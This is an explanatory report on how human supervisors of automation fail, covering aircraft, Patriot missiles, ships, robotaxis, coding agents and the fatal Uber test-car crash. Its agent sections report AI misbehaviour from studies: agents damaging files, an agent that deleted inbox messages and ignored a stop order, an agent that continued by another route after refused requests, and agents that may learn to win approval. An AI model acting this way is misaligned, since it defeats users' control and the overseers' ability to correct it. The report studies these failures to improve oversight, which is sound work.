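| System detects its limits | Partly | Not in the 2003 shootdowns | Partly | Often |
| Well-practised skill | Not at cruising height | Mostly drills | Depends on the operator | Answers questions instead of driving |
| Stopping is safer | No | Depends on the target | Often not | Usually, for the car itself |

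If a setting lacks one of the listed conditions, this undermines only the findings that depend on that condition. The vigilance decrement appeared in Mackworth's clock test, where there was nothing to steer or stop, so it could affect anyone who watches for rare events. But the average takeover times measured in cars depend on nearly all the listed conditions.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

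The co-pilot at the controls took over almost at once, and within four seconds he had pulled the nose up sharply enough to set off a brief stall warning. This would have counted as a fast takeover in a driving experiment, but he kept the nose too high. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and a synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" for most of the next minute. Neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute.

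French investigators could not establish why the crew did not act on the stall warning, but they found several likely reasons. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, so the pilots may not have picked out the new one. They may also have disbelieved it. In earlier incidents of this kind, almost every crew that heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. A guidance symbol had also reappeared on the pilot's display, and following it meant raising the nose. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said he had the impression of speed.

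The warning then became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data they needed to detect a stall, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning but was the wrong action.

#### What carries over to the cockpit

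The findings on false alarms carry over well, because the crew had reason to doubt a warning that other crews had dismissed. The advice to give warnings through several senses carries over less well. A stalling aircraft shakes, so these pilots probably felt vibration as well as hearing a sound, a combination that works in driving simulators. But the pilot may have thought the shaking meant excessive speed, whereas drivers in the experiments knew what the vibration meant.

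Extra time helps only if the supervisor can find out what has gone wrong, so a longer time budget might not have helped this crew either. They had 46 seconds before the continuous warning, far more than a driver gets, but nothing on their displays stated that the airspeed was unreliable. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

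The right response was also different from that of a driver heading for a stopped car, who has to act promptly. This aircraft would have stayed safe while the speed readings were missing if the pilot had held the pitch and thrust steady and made small corrections to keep the wings level. His large inputs were more dangerous than a slow response would have been. Crews hardly ever flew by hand at that height and had little skill at it to lose, so his problem was not quite the skill decay found in other airline pilots.

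Having a second person did not provide an independent check either. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but then went back to looking for the fault. The sidesticks on an A330 are not linked, so he could not easily see that his colleague was still pulling back. In the shared-steering experiments, drivers could feel through the wheel how the machine was steering.

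Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and landed safely, so this accident does not show that an abrupt handover usually ends in one. None of the crews studied had carried out the emergency procedure that the airline and Airbus were counting on, and their safe landings made the risk look smaller than it was.

#### A fallback that lands the aircraft

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its equivalent of a car's minimal risk manoeuvre is an automatic landing. Garmin, an avionics company, sells a system called Autoland for some smaller aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a suitable airport, announces its plan by radio, lands and brakes to a stop.

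Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined King Air near Denver. It had switched on automatically after the cabin lost pressure. Its radio message reported an incapacitated pilot, but the operator later said that both pilots were conscious, had put on oxygen masks and had chosen to leave the system in control. The landing is good evidence that Autoland works in a real emergency, but weaker evidence that it works when nobody aboard can fly, because these pilots could have taken over.

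Such a system might not have saved Air France 447, since an automatic landing also needs reliable airspeed. But the displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Automation that held pitch and thrust steady for that minute, and told the crew why, could have made their takeover much easier.

### A veto over a missile launch

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both cases. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and investigated the shootdowns.

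The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending them only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the units were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself. One launcher fired, and its interceptor, searching for the nonexistent missile, found the F-18 instead.

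Drivers who miss a mode change make a similar mistake, and the Army's trust in Patriot resembles automation complacency. Hawley writes that apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War led the Army to rely on the automatic mode without preparing crews to supervise it. He had warned against this in 1992, so he is hardly neutral, but his account closely fits the second shootdown, in which the safeguard depended on an officer remembering what one order would do.

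Findings about where a driver looks apply poorly to air defence. A driver who looks up can see a stopped car directly, but a Patriot operator sees only a symbol that the computer has already classified. Looking at the symbol for longer does not reveal that it is a Tornado jet, so a camera tracking the crew's gaze could have rated them all attentive despite the misclassification.

Stopping is also not a safe default. Suppose p is the probability that the target is friendly, A is the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and M is the cost of letting a real missile through. An operator should veto the launch when

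pA > (1 − p)M

which means when p is above M / (A + M). If the two costs are equal, she should veto only when the target is more likely friendly than not.

According to Hawley, two of 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only this figure should have let the system fire every time if she thought hitting a friendly aircraft was as bad as failing to fire at an enemy target. If she thought it more than 4.5 times as bad, she should have vetoed every launch. To do better than either policy, she needs information the computer has not used, such as a report of friendly aircraft nearby, and enough time to apply it. Ballistic missile engagements allow very little time, and Hawley considers them too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly. A veto alone therefore gives the operator little real control.

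After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley says it in effect removed Patriot from combat, because a missile could arrive before the unit got permission to fire. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested under attack.

#### Practising for the wrong emergency

The Army's inquiries criticised training that consisted of rote drills. Hawley and colleagues observed that crews learned the facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but had little practice judging what each situation called for. They recommend realistic scenarios, detailed feedback and enough time to build expertise. They also cite research in which experts needed less constant contact with a situation and recovered their understanding of it faster after an interruption.

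The Air France co-pilots had a similar gap in their training. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Drivers in takeover experiments also expect the takeover request, so the evidence in all three fields may not show how people react when surprised.

The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He also objects that the Army moves people to other jobs before they become proficient. A car maker has even less control over the training of the people who supervise its cars.

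### Catching up after an interruption at sea

Dynamic positioning keeps a ship or floating platform in one place by adjusting its thrusters automatically. Drilling rigs, diving support ships and cable-laying ships use it. If the thrusters fail, the vessel drifts, which can be disastrous when it is connected to a well or close to another platform. The operator may therefore have to take control quickly after hours with little to do.

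In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a way to help such an operator catch up. They trained 22 students on a simulator that showed nine changing values, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. Each student completed 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half of them, an unrelated attention task took the student away from the display for the last two minutes. An alarm then sounded, and the student had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel.

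In half the scenarios, the display added an arrow beside any value that had risen or fallen significantly. The arrow stayed after the value settled, so a student who had been away could still see that it had changed. She had to decide for herself whether the change was dangerous.

| | Correct responses | Average time when correct | Mental effort (0–150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 |
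| Not interrupted, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 |

The arrows restored nearly all the accuracy that students lost through the interruption, but removed little of the delay. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain this with a theory that recovery requires a person to remember what she was doing and find out what has changed. The arrows help only with finding the changes.

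The gain in accuracy is convincing for such a small study, since the same students did the task with and without arrows. The gain in speed is less convincing because it was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone. The researchers recruited students because experienced operators were hard to find, but a professional might know at once which two or three values to check. The students also didn't have to steer a vessel after choosing a response.

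Students who had not been interrupted did not benefit from the arrows, and some found them annoying. The drop from 80% to 70% could be due to chance, but it is a reason to show the arrows only when someone returns to the display. A Level 3 car could similarly show a driver who looks up which vehicles had appeared or changed lanes while she was reading. Cars would still need a different kind of help in an emergency, because a car at 120 km/h covers 800 metres in the 24 seconds that a ship's operator can sometimes take.

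### One person for many cars

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, can request help from a person in a distant office when they meet something unclear. At Waymo, the largest US operator, this remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path, and the car still does the driving. She does not have to watch any one car for hours or grab a wheel, so findings on takeover times and vibrating seats have little relevance to her. But she is, in effect, interrupted all day, because she must use cameras to understand a street she has never seen and then do the same for another car somewhere else.

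Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. The basic formula is

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run without help, and interaction time is how long the person spends helping it. If a car runs for 300 seconds between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, the formula gives 11 cars per person, with ten driving themselves while the person helps the other.

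At 11 cars she is busy every second, because 11 requests of 30 seconds fill the whole 330-second cycle. This works only if the cars take turns perfectly. Suppose instead that both times vary at random, following exponential distributions with the same averages. Queueing theory then gives these waits:

| Staffing | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|
| 1 person, 6 cars | 19 s |
| 1 person, 11 cars | 64 s |
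| 4 people sharing 44 cars | 31 s |

Sharing a queue halves the wait without adding staff, because a car no longer waits for a busy assistant while another is free. A large fleet can therefore run with fewer assistants per car, as long as the requests are independent.

They are not independent when one event affects many cars. Imagine that 40 of those 44 cars ask for help at the same moment. Each of the four assistants has ten requests to answer, so the last car in each queue waits for nine others, or 270 seconds, and the average wait is 135 seconds. In general, if k cars call at once and m people answer,

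longest wait = (k/m, rounded up, − 1) × interaction time

Keeping the longest wait to a minute would take 14 people, more than three times the normal staff. Thirty seconds may also be too short, because the interrupted students in the ship experiment needed nearly that long to choose from six responses, even though they had seen the situation before they were called away.

#### San Francisco without traffic lights

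On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the streets and at junctions, some blocked other traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

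The cars had detected an uncertain situation, requested help and waited, but there was not always someone free to answer. A single stopped car can be safe and still be a nuisance, but dozens can hold up buses and fire engines. The risk from stopping in lane therefore spread across a city, whereas with a private car it falls mainly on the traffic behind.

#### What the staffing figures can show

Cruise, a rival robotaxi company that has since closed, said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It also said that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. An assistant with 20 cars would be busy for 40% to 80% of her shift. That leaves some room for random peaks, but not for half the fleet needing help at once.

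Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though some of the cars would have been parked or charging. If each request took 30 seconds, the formula would require an average of 21 minutes between requests from a car. Requests may well be that infrequent on an ordinary day. But if 700 cars called at once, the last would wait 270 seconds, as in the small example.

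Neither ratio alone shows whether a fleet is safe. A company can lower its staffing because its cars need less help, or because it lets them wait longer for it. To tell which, a regulator would need the longest waits as well as the average, and a test of what happens when a whole district loses power or mobile coverage.

Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Waymo's remedy of letting cars decide more for themselves shortens the queue but removes a human check at a junction where the lights have failed. Another option is to group requests with the same cause, so that one assistant could confirm how all 40 cars should treat dark signals. She would have time to think, but if she got it wrong, all 40 cars would make the same mistake.

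## Does supervision of AI agents fail in the same way?

Supervising a coding agent is much like assisting a robotaxi remotely. The agent works alone for a while, then stops to ask a question and waits for an answer. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, run commands and test the results. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the software that turns a model's output into actions a "harness". It can hold an action back until a person approves it.

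The supervisor can look at four things, and each leaves something out.

| What she sees | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Before one action | Often the effect of the command |
| Plan | Before the work starts | Whether the agent will follow it |
| Log and displayed reasoning | During the work or after it | Sometimes the real reason for an action |
| Finished work | At the end | Faults that no test covers |

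For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 74% of those surveyed said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they check its logs or reasoning. But 42% sometimes skip the reasoning because they are tired, short of time or faced with too much of it.

Only the approval prompt involves the supervisor in each action, and it can be hard to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports in both groups.

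### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of working faster.

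Many users stop supervising individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users who still receive prompts approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Measuring carelessness requires inserting a command that the user ought to reject.

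Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Using both checks together would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

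Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic says the command appeared partway through the session, but doesn't say that its position was chosen at random. Even a random position would not entirely solve the problem, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

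Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have picked up the habit of approving commands in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command. If a tester who reads a prompt rejects 90% of dangerous commands, the 13.6% rejection rate would mean only about 15% of testers were reading. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so readers cannot tell from its figures whether testers were inattentive or reluctant to reject.

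#### How far the result carries

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said, reasonably, that they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful, but evidently not careful enough. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for developers protecting their own projects, but these limitations can't easily explain such a large gap between people and software.

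Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action by hand blocked 59.6% of these seven.

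Several differences could account for the gap. More than a third of Yan's actions deserved a second look, so participants had reason to stay suspicious. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. Participants spent only about two and a half minutes deciding over the whole task. Even so, they let through about 40% of the actions that nobody had asked for.

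Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and rejecting it early saves work. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, so we cannot use the two rates alone to compare how well people detect danger in prompts and in plans.

### Checks that miss the fault

Finding a fault in finished code takes work, unlike approving a dangerous command, which takes one careless click. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people do that work. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the tests but broke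 one of the written requirements. The instructions stated that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had not simply accepted the code.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
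| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in another way. The largest drop was between the number of participants who checked at all and the number who checked the right thing. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this defect. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero. Five participants produced this kind of evidence but did not see what it meant, much as some drivers in Gothenburg looked at the obstacle but did not steer.

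A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with failed tests, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Fading care also does not easily explain a rate as low as 9%. Participants who met the silent defect before any failure in that round fixed 39%, so if the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. Harder tasks may partly explain the six people's low rate, since success rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Adjusting for difficulty did not remove the difference, but 11 cases are too few to settle the matter.

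#### What the sensors missed

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing. Data from neither device reliably indicated whether someone would find the defect. People who found defects moved their eyes less on average, but this pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers compared each person's successful and unsuccessful tasks.

Time was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of the extra time may have gone into making the fix. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A monitoring system that treated an idle keyboard as inattention would therefore have flagged some of the best supervisors.

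These were small tasks with planted faults, and one participant said they felt too unimportant for much effort. Professional developers working on a large project might check more carefully, or might have far too much code to check.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than she can review them. She falls back on quick judgements and loses track of the work. She also gets less practice at the tasks the agent now does, so she becomes less able to judge them. If developers then train agents on her approvals, the agents may get better at winning approval than at doing work that deserves it.

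The links in this chain have very different support.

| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop examining what they approve | Anthropic's test; users' own reports | Research on complacency |
| Supervisors lose track of the work | Interviews with developers | Experiments on loss of situation awareness |
| Skills fade with use | Users' own reports; a study of students | Pilots; research on chatbots |
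| Weaker skills make supervision worse | Less proficient programmers fixed fewer silent defects | Bainbridge's argument |
| Careless approvals make agents worse | No direct test | People prefer chatbots that flatter them |

The claim about fading skill most needs evidence gathered over time. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students using coding agents understood the code less well, but those students might never have learned the skill rather than lost it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This might happen while a person is doing less of the writing, without any lasting loss.

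Some results from *Looks Fine to Me* count against a strong version of the argument. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no worse at fixing silent defects, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect. They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. Supervising with feedback apparently improved their performance, at least in the short term, much as feedback helped Mackworth's participants. Agent users seldom get this feedback, because a mistake they approved may surface weeks later or never.

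One objection is that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while the work is under way. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned where to focus their attention, though interrupting more often doesn't mean they interrupt at the right moments.

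The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, but it matters to developers because some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions when to ask her again. If she approved 50 commands because she was tired, such a system would learn that she does not want to be asked. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a preference.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to test whether supervisors still catch them, and giving those who don't a break or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was in effect one such test. Planted errors would also make bad requests more common, which should keep supervisors more willing to reject requests. The drawback is that an employer could use the results to rate its staff.

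### A takeover request for software

A car issues a takeover request because it has detected a limit, whereas many approval prompts for AI agents appear because the action belongs to a certain category, such as running a shell command. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and every action triggers a prompt, 999 prompts in 1,000 are false alarms. For a prompt to work like a takeover request, the system would need a way to detect that the particular action is beyond what the agent should decide.

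#### Who detects the limit

An AI agent can ask for human help itself, and the Singapore Consensus reports that agents check in more often as tasks get more complex. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may not realize it needs to ask. Level 2 driving automation has the same problem, since a defect the system doesn't detect triggers no takeover request.

A separate check avoids relying on the agent's own judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful for a slower second stage to examine. An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

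If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a check with those rates would flag about 483 of 100,000 actions. Of those flags, 83 (17%) would be correct, compared with the 0.1% of all actions that would be dangerous. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of changes does not clearly permit overwriting their history.

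Any check that looks at one action at a time can also miss harm because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer list and to publish a web page, and do harm only by combining the two.

#### What a pause costs

Unlike a car travelling at 120 km/h, an AI agent can usually stop before its next step and wait, overnight if necessary, until its supervisor understands the situation. The time budget for taking over control, which dominates research on driving, therefore hardly matters for most agent work. A supervisor who takes ten minutes to understand a request may be doing her job well.

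Waiting can still cause problems. The user may return in the morning to find that the agent stopped five minutes after she left. Some work, such as moving a live database, is unsafe to leave half done, and other people may change the same files while the agent waits.

The harness must enforce the pause, because telling the agent to pause may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system that halts between steps. If the user changes the instructions, TaskVM discards any action the agent proposed before the change, but it cannot take back an action already under way.

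#### What the person has to see

Someone returning to an agent's work needs to know what has changed, as did the students who came back to the ship simulator. A full log includes this information, but it can be hard to find. Salerno and colleagues found that 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, even though many skip the reasoning they already receive. The researchers recommend making consequential actions easier to find instead of showing more of everything.

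TaskVM puts side by side what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently show. If the user postpones a project briefing by a day, for example, the calendar and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. A separate model checks fresh screenshots before the system marks the task complete, so the agent cannot certify its own work.

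In automated tests, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. It took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. In a study with 37 people, users felt more able to recover from errors with TaskVM than with a chat interface, and they trusted it more. Yang and colleagues had made the agent's actions identical in both, so the study shows that people preferred TaskVM's display, but it doesn't show that they caught more mistakes with it.

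The request also has to make clear what a refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Users should be able to choose between refusing one command and ruling out everything that would have the same effect.

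#### Whether the work can be undone

Yang and colleagues sort actions into three kinds. A user can fully reverse the first kind, for instance by clearing an unsent draft. She can only compensate for the second, for instance by sending a correction after a mistaken message. The third kind, such as completing a payment, is irreversible. Few actions in driving are of the first kind, which gives agents a safety advantage over cars.

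It also suggests when to interrupt. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, h the chance that the person would catch it, L the loss that nobody could undo, and C the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

p × h × L > C

Suppose an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. If the supervisor catches 90% of harmful actions, asking her saves $9 on average. If she catches 13.6%, it saves $1.36, which may be less than the cost of interrupting her. Each extra prompt may also lower h for later prompts. L is close to zero for an action she can reverse completely, if she notices the mistake in time. She may not notice a silent defect until other work depends on it.

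### Fewer prompts, staged requests or automated screening

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often and only about actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to show that sending every risky action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this, if the fall in the share of dangerous actions caught, from 17% to 5%, comes from the number of prompts. A supervisor who sees everything catches 5% of the dangerous actions. If a filter shows her only a few prompts, and these include 70% of the dangerous actions, she catches 17% of those, or 12% overall, which is more than twice as many but still very few.

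Yan's experiment gives less support to the case for fewer prompts. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than participants who decided on all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result does not refute the case for fewer prompts. It does show that people can still approve actions that go too far after a model has filtered out most of the acceptable ones.

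Letting users write rules in advance did no better. A third group in the same experiment could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action by hand. Yan assigned some of the later participants directly to this group instead of at random, so part of the difference could come from who was in it.

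Staged requests give the person several smaller decisions, as they do for drivers approaching a motorway exit. An agent could present its plan, check in at an intermediate step and then show the result. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, where one early error can force a restart. However, preferring these checks doesn't show that people catch errors at them. In interview research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, developers said they treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, so something still has to compare the agent's actions with its plan.

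The Singapore Consensus describes two ways Amazon's Bedrock Agents can involve a user. In simple cases, the user only confirms an action. In others, the system returns control to the user, who can change the details or add information before the agent acts. The second arrangement requires the user to make part of the decision, which experiments on automation suggest would help the user understand it.

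Automated screening has the best measured performance at catching individual dangerous actions, but its benefit depends on what happens after it flags one. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven excessive actions and three that the task required. Blocking all ten would have stopped every excessive action, but also three necessary ones. Participants who were asked about the flagged actions allowed nearly all the necessary ones, but also 46% of the excessive ones. Auto mode instead blocks a flagged action and lets the agent look for a safer route, so the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm.

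After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is the closest these systems come to a takeover request, and it happens when the agent is having trouble and the user has probably stopped following its work. None of these studies measured how well people respond at that point. Anthropic also still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people are left with the hardest decisions, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

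## Who answers for misbehaviour when a human was supposed to be watching?

When a supervisor misses something and someone is hurt, answering for it can mean facing prosecution, paying compensation, or explaining what went wrong and fixing it, and these may fall to different people. The first time a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, the company settled with her family and changed its practices, but only the supervisor faced criminal charges.

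### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo equipped with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber was aiming for a Level 4 car, but during testing Vasquez had to watch the road and intervene if necessary, much like a Level 2 driver.

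NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
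| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

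Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay before the alert because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the car did not alert her when the delay began. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If the car had braked at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

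While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

#### The safeguards Uber removed

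The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed, but in closed-course tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the car avoided a dummy or slowed down substantially. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

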